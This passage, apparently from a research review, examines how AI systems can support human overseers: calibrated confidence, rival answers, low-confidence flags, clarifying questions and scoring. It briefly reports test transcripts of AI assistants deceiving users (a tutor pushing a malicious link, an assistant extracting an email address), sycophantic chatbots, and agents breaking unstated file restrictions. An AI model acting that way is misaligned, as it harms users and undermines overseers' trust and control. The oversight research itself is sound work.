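In the fact-checking task, the most accurate policy let the AI decide the cases on which it was confident and left the rest to people, who could see its estimate. Showing them the estimate barely improved accuracy, because an uncertain prediction is of little use. The researchers then calculated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of the cases, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

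However, the experiment only compared ways of disclosing one estimate. Giving the overseer rival answers, contrary evidence or questions might change the curve itself. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the method assumes a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability the AI's signal conveys. It argues that the choice between assisting people and automating their decisions should depend heavily on how much their information overlaps with the AI's. Untrained participants checking general facts probably have little information to add to a leading model's, but a doctor who has examined the patient may know a good deal that the model does not.

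The case also depends on the AI's confidence being well calibrated. In the LSAT experiment, students who saw the AI's probability for each answer got 47.0% of questions right, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only its answer. The model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities were little help in finding its errors.

### Suggesting a balance that the evidence lacks

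If the software puts the chance of cancer at 4% and then lists three signs for cancer and three against, the two outcomes look equally likely, and the radiologist may think the chance is much higher than 4%. Journalists call it false balance when a news story gives a fringe view the same space as a well-supported one.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to displayed disagreement whether or not it is informative. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI, even when the dissent was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites two studies in which contrastive explanations, which give the case for and against an answer, reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with two AI assistants. When both assistants gave the same correct answer, teams switched to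 it 82% of the time. When the assistants disagreed, switching fell to 45%, even if one of them was right. Some of that hesitation was reasonable, since the teams could not know which assistant to believe.

The effect may extend to people who only witness the disagreement. In an experiment with 135 adults, a chatbot played a human doctor who consulted an AI about a patient's mental health. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* reports that the AI's disagreement with the doctor made the medical question seem more uncertain to participants. They were acting as patients, so this is only indirect evidence about overseers.

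A designer can reduce false balance by giving each rival its own probability. Three diagnoses at 90%, 6% and 4% do not look equally likely. Hiding disagreement can also bias people, because they read too much into agreement. Some participants in the used-car experiment saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts matched. Seeing matching verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the correction of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Seeing conflicting verdicts changed almost nothing, so showing dissent risks false balance but does not always cause it.

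### Keeping score

Overseers can check a numerical forecast against what happens later. One common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 4% forecast of cancer scores 0.04² = 0.0016 if the patient does not have cancer and 0.96² = 0.92 if they do. Over 100 patients of whom four have cancer, a system that always gave 4% would average 0.038, while one that always gave 40% would average 0.168. A hospital could therefore identify the worse system from its records. It could not score a system that wrote "cancer is unlikely, but other readings are possible" each time, because that sentence is consistent with the patient having cancer or not.

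An AI can invite disagreement without being vague, so this good argument against vagueness doesn't rule out invitations. The software can record its estimate before it shows the radiologist anything, then ask for the radiologist's view or point out a suspicious edge. The hospital can score the recorded estimate and also count how often the radiologist's changes improved on it. Scoring also requires a known outcome, and if an overseer blocks an AI agent's plan as dangerous, nobody may ever learn whether the plan would have caused harm.

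### People who resent disagreement or enjoy an argument

An AI that volunteers objections may lose credibility with the people it is meant to help. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports on three experiments in which participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, the underlying paper, involved 3,285 people and four political topics. An overseer who reacts this way might dismiss a contrary reading as bias. However, professionals may react less strongly to disagreement about a scan than members of the public do to disagreement about politics. The same reaction would also hurt a plain estimate, because an estimate of 4% with no reasons attached contradicts a radiologist who sees a tumour as much as a list of reasons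 does.

Inviting people to argue with an AI can also make them harder to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and a colleague in which participants talked with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Those who believed it was a person argued back more than those who knew it was an AI, apparently because they thought a person could be persuaded. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded too, the participants argued more and the AI lost some of its persuasive advantage. Tomaino explains that arguing makes people produce reasons for the view they already hold, which strengthens it.

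An AI that says it is willing to change its mind may therefore make overseers hold more firmly to their first opinion. A radiologist would then be more likely to keep a correct first reading, but also a mistaken one. Asking a specific question about the evidence, such as whether the patient has had earlier surgery, seems less likely to start an argument than offering to debate.

### What it means if a pause helps

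Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an answer, for instance by asking them for their own answer first. Jessica Hullman questioned research on it in a 2022 post on a statistics blog. She wrote that if a simple interruption improves decisions, researchers may have been wrong to assume that people were deliberating in the first place. The finding may also be of little use for understanding harder cases, in which people do think but start from mistaken beliefs. A pause would not help a radiologist who has considered the spiky edges of a nodule and still trusts the software more than their own judgment.

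Hullman also conceded that stopping to think might have a large effect compared with the alternatives, and that dismissing the method for being simple would be unfair. She suggested using it as a baseline. Suppose a hospital tests software that lists rival diagnoses and finds that radiologists catch more errors. The list may have helped, or it may only have slowed them down. To find out which, the hospital could have a third group wait for the same time without seeing a list. If that group did as well as the one that saw the list, the hospital could keep the plain estimate and add a pause.

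A commenter on the post objected that interruptions are less trivial than they sound, because people rarely interrupt themselves. The commenter recalled arriving at work after a 45-minute drive and realising they had not been attending to any of it.

Overseers can also choose not to pay attention. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* reports that overreliance depended on the effort and benefits of checking. People relied on the AI less blindly when an explanation made its answer easier to verify or when more money was at stake. This supports the plain estimate where errors do little harm and checking is slow. It also suggests that an invitation could do more than a pause if it pointed to evidence that the overseer can verify quickly.

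### Rare errors disappear in an average

Average accuracy is a poor measure of oversight meant to catch a few serious errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters' accuracy on unsafe plans was 8.5 percentage points lower with Sonnet's candidate answers than without them. If one plan in a hundred were unsafe, that drop would lower overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. A gain of a tenth of a point on the safe plans would more than offset it, so the design that let more dangerous plans through would score higher overall.

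The same applies to *r*, which gives equal weight to all the AI's errors. An overseer with an error recovery of 47.5% might still miss every disastrous error. To find out whether an invitation helps overseers catch serious errors, an organisation would have to measure recovery separately for its gravest cases. These are usually so rare that it would have to plant some, as airport security services do when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

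## Whether showing alternatives helps people catch errors

An AI can invite disagreement by showing the overseer other possible answers. In a full version of this design, mammography software would first answer that there is no cancer, then name the closest alternative, a small tumour. It would explain that the two answers differ in how they interpret a faint irregularity, which it treated as normal tissue overlapping in the image. Finally, it would state that a tumour is more likely if the irregularity also appears in the second view of the same breast, because overlapping tissue usually shows up from only one angle.

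The last step gives the radiologist something to check within seconds. Without it, "possibly a small tumour" adds little beyond a reminder that the software can be wrong.

### Considering the opposite

The idea comes from psychology. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one that it does not. People in such experiments tend to rate the study that supports their side as better conducted, and they finish more convinced than they began. Telling the students to be as objective as possible made little difference. The bias largely disappeared when students had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

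By analogy, a standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" probably does little, while showing a specific alternative might do more. But the students had to imagine the opposite themselves, whereas an AI that lists alternatives supplies them for the overseer. Some overseers may need that help, since participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues rarely thought of other analyses themselves. Only six of the 48 named a specific change to the variables or the statistical model, and one said they were too rusty to think of suitable methods. However, reading a list takes less thought than writing one, so it may also do less to change people's minds.

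### One analysis or several

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this with the same 48 people, who knew some statistics but not enough to build a set of alternative analyses themselves. The two questions in the experiment were whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether group size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. Competent analysts can reach opposite results on each. For each question, an AI agent ran nine analyses that experts had specified.

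Participants gave an estimate and a range of plausible values, studied the results, and then gave both again without the results in view. For one question, they saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result. For the other, half of them saw three analyses, those with the lowest, median and highest results, and half saw all nine. The display of multiple analyses listed the results in order above a grid of the choices behind each one, and clicking on a choice showed the reasons for it.

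| Measure | Change when people saw several analyses | Range of uncertainty | Probability that the change is in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 | 99.9% |
| Distance of final estimate from the median result (standardised) | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 | 96% |
| Width of stated range, as a share of the scale | +0.02 | −0.02 to +0.05 | 74% |
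| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds | +103 to +173 | over 99.9% |
| Load from the task's complexity (1 to 9) | +0.67 | +0.24 to +1.09 | 99% |
| Load from the presentation (1 to 9) | +0.41 | +0.01 to +0.80 | 95% |
| Productive mental effort (1 to 9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 | 82% |

The weight of advice falls by a large amount, 0.63 on a standardised scale. Someone who would move 70% of the way towards an extreme result after seeing it alone would move only 42% of the way after seeing it among others.

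People's stated ranges hardly widened, which is odd because they had just seen sound analyses reach opposite conclusions. Their own accounts suggest why. Seven participants said they had become less certain, but five focused on the median result and four looked for the one correct analysis. For some people, then, the display probably replaced one anchor with another. Only one participant picked the analysis closest to their existing belief, but the danger is real because a long enough list of alternative analyses will contain support for almost any opinion.

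Showing nine analyses instead of three brought little further benefit. The weight of advice fell by another 0.08 and review time rose by about 26 seconds, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. With only 24 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Three is still the better default, since the agent has to compute every extra analysis and the overseer has to read it.

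The extra time matters more in some jobs than in others. An analyst can easily spare 138 seconds before making a major recommendation, but a radiologist who spent that much longer on each of 100 mammograms would need almost four more hours.

The study's design limits what we can conclude from the result. The participants were novices, and experienced analysts might have thought of the alternatives unprompted. Experts had written those alternatives, whereas a working agent would have to find its own and could miss the one that matters. The single analysis was always extreme, so the experiment measured the benefit where it should be greatest, because people shown only the median result would have anchored on a reasonable figure. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by excluding weights of advice below −0.5 or above 1.5, after some participants gave erratic estimates.

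More importantly, neither question had a right answer, so the experiment shows that people anchored less but cannot show that they caught more errors. The display also did not recommend any of the analyses, although two participants asked for a recommendation. An AI normally puts its own answer first, and people may pay less attention to alternatives listed below it.

### Two likely answers to hard questions

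*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on questions with known answers. Its 1,886 questions covered specialist knowledge, factual research, long documents and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The researchers selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, had low confidence. 46 people answered them after seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The results below cover the 122 questions that the researchers had not used for tuning.

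| Questions | People alone | People shown two answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |
| 46 that the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| 76 that the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |

Two-thirds of the overall gain came from questions that the AI had answered correctly. The gain on its errors was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point loss to a 13-point gain. The AI alone was right on 37.7% of the questions, so people with its help did barely better than if they had copied its answers. When Xu and colleagues took the majority answer of three people instead of individual answers, the help raised accuracy only from 35.2% to 38.5%.

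People could beat the AI because it was seldom right. Under the break-even condition from the previous section, they needed to be only about 0.6 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. They corrected 24.6% of wrong answers and abandoned 39.1% of right ones, a ratio of 0.63. The same behaviour would greatly reduce accuracy with an AI that is usually right.

People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, those who adopted a suggestion were right in 22% of cases, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct, while those who rejected the suggestions were right in 29%.

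People did not always choose the correct answer when it was on the list. Among questions where one of the AI's two suggestions was right, Xu and colleagues found 24 on which most people chose it and 20 on which most did not. In two of the harder sets of questions, the correct answer that people passed over was often the second suggestion. They seemed to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second. A designer could vary the order, but that would hide which answer the AI rates as more likely.

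The suggestions helped most when people could check them easily. In questions about a long story, for example, readers could use a suggested answer to work out what to look for and then find the passage. On tedious logic problems, people could rely on a wrong suggestion instead of doing the careful work required. On 15 questions, neither suggestion was right and people answered incorrectly after seeing them, although most people working alone had answered correctly. On 18 others, most people found the right answer even though neither suggestion contained it.

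These results are less discouraging than those of Shi and colleagues, whose raters saw up to three candidate answers and became much less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues offered help only where the model was unsure, and people working alone so rarely answered correctly when the model was wrong that their accuracy on those questions could not fall much. Neither study found a clear improvement in accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong.

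Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones. The model answered the ones it was confident about and passed the rest to a person. This worked for questions that chain several facts together, but it failed on all 17 deception questions. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A list of rival answers could fail the same way if every entry addressed the wrong question.

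### Sending the right cases to people

An organisation could instead leave most answers to the AI and give people only the cases they judge better than it does. Xu and colleagues tested this on a wider set of questions. The AI got 68.9% of them right, and the majority answer among human raters was right on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy to about 78%.

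The best rules the researchers tried reached 69.3%. One of them used the human answer only if the person's confidence was above one threshold and the AI's was below another. The gain of 0.4 points is less than a twentieth of what perfect choices would have gained, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance. The rules rarely found the right cases because the model was often about as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

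The type of case may be a better guide. In the disagreements, the researchers noticed that people caught social manipulation that the model missed, such as an assistant steering a conversation to get a researcher's email address. The model caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources. The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards in a small number of transcripts, so it needs to be tested on new data.

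The 8.9% is also specific to lay raters working with one small model. Specialists would presumably correct more errors on graduate-level science questions, while a stronger model would leave fewer errors to correct.

### When the rivals are wrong too

In a contrastive explanation, the AI tells the overseer why it chose its answer over a particular alternative. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the alternative was the answer that an ordinary person would probably give. The 628 participants chose which of seven exercises was best for fictional people with various goals and abilities. For someone trying to lose weight, an explanation might be that running is better than pilates because it is better cardiovascular exercise.

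People who saw these comparisons learned more than people who saw a one-sided case for the AI's choice. They later got 47% of questions right without help, compared with 39%. But they were no better at resisting bad advice. Both groups followed the AI on 58% of the questions it got wrong.

The likely reason is that the alternative was also wrong. Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI to control its mistakes, and whenever it recommended a poor exercise, the explanation compared that exercise with an even worse one. Participants could reject both, but many seem to have chosen the better of the two. On these questions, people with any kind of AI help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

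When an AI's prediction is wrong, the alternatives it shows may be wrong too. This can't happen when only two answers are possible, because one of them must be right. It can easily happen when there are seven exercises or twenty diseases to choose from. It may be common in practice, since an AI that has misread a case will probably base its alternatives on the same misreading.

Telling people what would change the AI's answer can also make them accept it more readily. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 288 people decided on loan applications. Some saw counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the AI's decision, such as a higher income. These explanations increased reliance on the AI and reduced mental load, especially when the AI was right, even though people found them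 harder to understand. An overseer may take such an explanation as a sign of careful reasoning.

### Choices the agent made unasked

When an AI agent carries out a long task, the overseer may gain more from seeing the decisions behind the result than rival results. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sidecar, a side panel that follows an agent's work and lists choices that the user's instructions left open. If a user asks for a tool to organise a shared meal, the panel might show that the agent has picked a formula for how many dishes to prepare. It also suggests directions the user has not considered, such as tracking allergies. The user can discuss any of these choices or suggestions in a chat without interrupting the agent.

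Sixteen employees of a large technology company used agents to make short promotional videos or simple web tools, once with the Sidecar panel and once without it. Six of them noticed decisions they didn't want while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted something else and stepped in. Without the panel, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only after seeing the finished interface.

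Participants gave a median rating of 6 on a seven-point scale for having considered alternatives they would not have thought of when they used Sidecar, and 4 without it. Their rating for mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. They opened 40% of the 112 items the panel displayed. One participant said new suggestions kept arriving before they had finished thinking about the last one. A designer with no coding background had no use for a note about an algorithm and would rather have known where the agent got its fonts and spacing. A useful list has to suit the person reading it, because people can judge only the choices they understand.

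Pu and colleagues did not measure whether the finished work was better or how many unwanted choices participants missed. The comparison interface had no side panel, so the chat may explain some of the benefit that seems to come from the list of decisions. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest, so their interest could fade over weeks of use. Still, catching an unwanted choice halfway through is valuable when the rest of the work will build on it.

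### Asking before acting

An agent that asked about these choices first would not need to show them later. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, includes a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. An older model, CodeLlama-70B, sorted the list in ascending order without asking.

Asking for missing information can improve an agent's results considerably. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) gave agents software problems with important details removed. A single agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 61.2% of them. A version that separated spotting missing information from writing code solved 69.4%, close to the rate agents achieve with full instructions. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complicated ones.

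The hard part is knowing which questions matter. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 419 tasks with missing details and 80 complete ones, allowing up to five questions per task. When prompted directly, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the questions that mattered, although 59% of the questions it asked were useful. Four models using the method from *Ask or Assume?* asked 24% of the questions that mattered, on average.

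Fang and colleagues raised this to 38% by testing each question before asking it. Their method generates two plausible answers, writes three programs for each, and runs all six programs on the same inputs. If the two sets of programs consistently produce different results on some input, the user's answer would change what the software does, so the method asks the question. Otherwise it drops the question. The method still missed most of the important questions, and more than half of those it asked were unnecessary.

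Agents are especially unlikely to ask about a rule that nobody has mentioned. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 20 combinations of models and supporting software on 48 tasks, removing or blurring different parts of the instructions. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57 percentage points, and some agents stopped to ask for information. When the restrictions were unclear, such as which files were off limits, agents completed almost as many tasks as before but kept to the intended restrictions 73 percentage points less often. The researchers estimated that answering the questions agents asked would help them finish some incomplete tasks but prevent few of these violations.

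An agent that breaks a rule it never received is hard to blame, but its overseer may know the rule and could recognise the violation in a list of what the agent did. So even an agent that asks good questions should show its main choices, ideally before acting on any that are hard to undo.

### What the list must contain

The previous section's formula for final accuracy also applies to an overseer who chooses between the AI's answer and a short list of rivals. Compared with accepting every answer, the change in accuracy is:

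gain = (1 − a) × l × p − a × (1 − g)

Error recovery is now *l*, the chance that the alternatives include the right answer when the AI is wrong, times *p*, the chance that the overseer then picks it. Suppose the mammography software is right 90% of the time, the list includes the right answer for 60% of its errors, and the radiologist then picks it half the time. The list recovers 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3% of all cases, so it improves accuracy only if the radiologist rejects fewer than about 3.3% of the software's right answers. If the list included the right answer for only 20% of the errors, that limit would fall to about 1.1%.

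Whether the radiologist can stay within the limit depends on what they know. Suppose the software gives calibrated estimates of 60% for a harmless cyst and 30% for a tumour. A radiologist with no other information would halve their chance of being right by switching to the tumour. Switching improves accuracy only if the radiologist has evidence that the software lacks or has misread. The list can then help by showing where that evidence matters.

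For the same reason, the AI's second most likely answer is not always the best alternative to show. In the aquarium example, an agent confident that the children lived in the state could have left the non-resident price off a list of its two most likely answers, even though the teacher could have known at a glance which price applied. An agent could look for such cases by adapting the test that Fang and colleagues used for questions. It would change one assumption and check whether the result changes. If the result does change, and the overseer is likely to know whether the assumption is true, the agent would show the assumption.

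## Whether flagging low confidence helps, and whether the AI knows when to flag

Some designers favour a compromise in which the AI invites disagreement only when its confidence is low, in cases where its predictions tend to be unreliable. The mammography software would give most of its all-clears without comment and flag the few doubtful ones for the radiologist to look at again.

Suppose the software is right on 90 images out of 100. It flags 20 images, including eight of its ten errors, so it is right on 12 of the flagged images, or 60%. The break-even condition requires a radiologist who reconsiders every image to be nine times as likely to correct a wrong prediction as to abandon a right one. A radiologist who reconsiders only the flagged images needs to be just 1.5 times as likely, and has a fifth as many images to reconsider. However, the radiologist will probably miss the two errors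 that the software didn't flag.

This works only if the AI can pick out its likely errors and people respond sensibly to the flag.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one along with its answer. Anyone can do this, even with commercial models whose internals they cannot inspect, but the wording of the request may affect the figure.

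A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and developers with more access can use the probability of the token that gives the answer as the model's confidence. Another method is to ask the model the same question ten times. If seven answers agree, the confidence is 70%. This takes ten times the computation, and a model that misreads an image the same way every time will appear certain.

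Developers can then recalibrate any of these figures against cases with known answers. If predictions made at 97% confidence are right 53% of the time, the system can report 53% instead. Temperature scaling, a common technique, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which makes extreme values less extreme. The correction may fail on cases that differ from those used to calibrate it, such as images from another hospital's scanner. Developers can also train a model to state more accurate probabilities, which a later section discusses.

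### Why calibration is not enough

Software that is right on 90% of images and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for flagging errors because it is the same for right and wrong predictions.

The Brier score partly reflects this. Here it is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If the software in the opening example reports 60% on the 20 flagged images and 97.5% on the other 80, of which it gets 78 right, it is just as well calibrated. But its Brier score is lower, at 0.0675, because its confidence varies with its accuracy.

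Researchers measure this separation directly with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 50%, the same as a coin flip, for the software that always reports 90% confidence, and 83% for the software that flags 20 images.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared three confidence figures in a puzzle game. A person described a puzzle piece, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to find it among 24 similar ones. The model chose the right piece in 53% of 554 placements.

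| Source of the confidence figure | Average confidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 97% | 0.439 | 64% |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated | 53% | 0.271 | 62% |
| Probabilities the model gave when asked | 55% | 0.253 | 65% |

Recalibration removed the overconfidence but did not improve the separation of right placements from wrong ones. All three figures ranked right placements above wrong ones more often than chance, but a system that reported 53% for every placement would have had a Brier score of 0.249, slightly better than any of the three.

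### How well recent models do

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. Each question had four options, so someone who guessed every time and honestly reported 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newer models in the test.

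Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions. If it had reported that figure as its confidence every time, its score would have been about 0.143, worse than its actual score, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But the test made this easier than it would be in most jobs. A quarter of the questions required first-hand knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and a model can recognise such questions from their wording. By contrast, a mammogram that software is about to misread may look ordinary.

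Good calibration on one task also does not guarantee it on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) quizzed newer models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 97% of the questions and reported an average confidence of 98%. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but reported only 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done so well on the multiple-choice questions, was right on 84% of the charts and reported 98%. An overseer who had learned to trust GPT-5.6 Sol at 98% would trust Gemini 3.1 Pro too much at the same reported confidence.

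Sánchez also tested six models as agents answering 41 questions from a collection of invented financial documents. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the relevant ones, accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. According to Sánchez, the models reported the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

The agents' behaviour was more informative for two of the models. Sometimes an agent used up its search allowance and had to answer with what it had found. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 44% of these forced answers and 88% of the others, and Fable 5 on 72% and 87%. A designer could flag forced answers without asking the model anything. But the other four models rarely or never ran out of searches, so this flag would have caught few or none of their errors. Sánchez also warns that several of the study's conclusions depend on how it graded the answers.

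### Errors that look like ordinary cases

Some causes of error lower a model's confidence much more than others. When Poelitz and colleagues made the descriptions in the puzzle game vaguer, the model made more errors and reported more uncertainty. But when they added pieces that closely resembled the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% while the stated uncertainty barely changed. The model often switched its main guess to a lookalike with almost the same confidence. Mammography software might similarly report low confidence on a blurred image but high confidence when it misses a tumour that resembles normal tissue.

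Confidence can also be least informative when the overseer and the AI disagree. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes a trivia tournament in which the AI's stated confidence was close to useless for telling who was right when people and the AI disagreed. One agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. The agents used older models such as GPT-4.1, but part of the problem would remain with better ones. People and AI tend to agree on easy questions, where high confidence is usually justified, so high confidence is more often unjustified when they disagree. This may also help explain why the routing rules tested by Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points.

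### Probabilities for puzzles, explanations for arguments

Even a good confidence figure helps only if people use it well. Cohen and colleagues tested this with RAVEN puzzles, in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel from eight options. They assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. One group worked alone. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or a probability for each option. Every student worked on ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six. The table also shows all four groups from the LSAT experiment described earlier.

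| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| RAVEN | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
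| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, probabilities produced the highest error recovery, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The probabilities came from an image-recognition network trained on these puzzles, while the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in the errors each group had to catch.

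AI-written explanations had a large, statistically significant advantage on the LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasoning suits verbal problems better than visual ones. The quality of the probabilities probably mattered too. The network often spread its probability over several options on the puzzles, whereas ChatGPT-5 was overconfident on the LSAT questions. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each option. If students saw all of these, some may have found the right answer by reading the comments on an option the model rejected.

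Explanations can also reassure people without helping them. In a smaller experiment, 27 students solved RAVEN puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 49%, when they saw an explanation or heatmap. Their confidence rose only after the explanation or heatmap appeared.

### Leaving only the close calls to people

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if the AI's answer were used whenever its top probability was more than ten percentage points above the next one, and the student's answer were used otherwise. This combination would have been right on 69.5% of the puzzles, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the same probabilities and 60% for the AI alone.

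The rule accepted 95.0% of the AI's right answers and corrected 31.2% of its errors. It did better than the students did on their own because about four-fifths of the right answers they abandoned were cases where the AI's top answer had a clear lead, while about five-sixths of their successful corrections were on close calls. On these puzzles, the gap between the top two probabilities was a good guide to when a student's judgment was worth using.

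The students could see the probabilities, so they could have followed this rule themselves, but they often overrode the AI when it had a clear lead. Telling people when not to intervene might therefore help as much as telling them when to intervene. But the result is only a calculation, because nobody worked under the rule. The researchers chose the ten-point threshold before looking at the students' performance, which guards against picking one that makes the rule look good. With only ten puzzles, though, moving one across the threshold could change the result by several points. Anyone following the rule would also accept every error on which the AI had a clear lead.

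### Three ways to add caution

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024; presented at CHI 2025) reports a larger randomised trial. The 400 participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The LSAT advice was right about half the time.

One group saw the plain advice. Another saw it with a disclaimer to verify the information, and a third saw it with the model's less certain words highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out. The table shows the LSAT results when the advice conflicted with a participant's first answer.

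| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

All three changes helped people resist wrong advice, although the disclaimer's result was borderline. Highlighting and leaving out the answer also seemed to make people less willing to accept right advice, but those declines were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer clearly improved appropriate reliance. People who saw it were 1.62 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times for plain advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and none of the changes improved appropriate reliance on the bean estimates.

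The participants' own confidence was also a poor guide. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Participants who saw the advice with highlighting also rated it as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw it without highlighting.

Highlighting individual words may fail because it marks the wrong kind of uncertainty. A model can give a word a low probability because several synonyms would fit equally well, even if the claim is certainly true. It can also write a false claim in highly predictable words.

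In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found other side effects of detailed flags. They asked 192 people eight medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o-mini that were right half the time. Depending on their group, participants saw no uncertainty information, one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the argument, or shading on uncertain words. Participants' accuracy was 62% to 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

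People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no flags. Those who saw a score for each step checked less, clicking on a source for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without flags, and searching the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that the diagram of scored steps let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. That would be a benefit if the scores were reliable, but GPT-4o-mini's were often overconfident, and checking less did not make people more accurate.

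### Words or numbers

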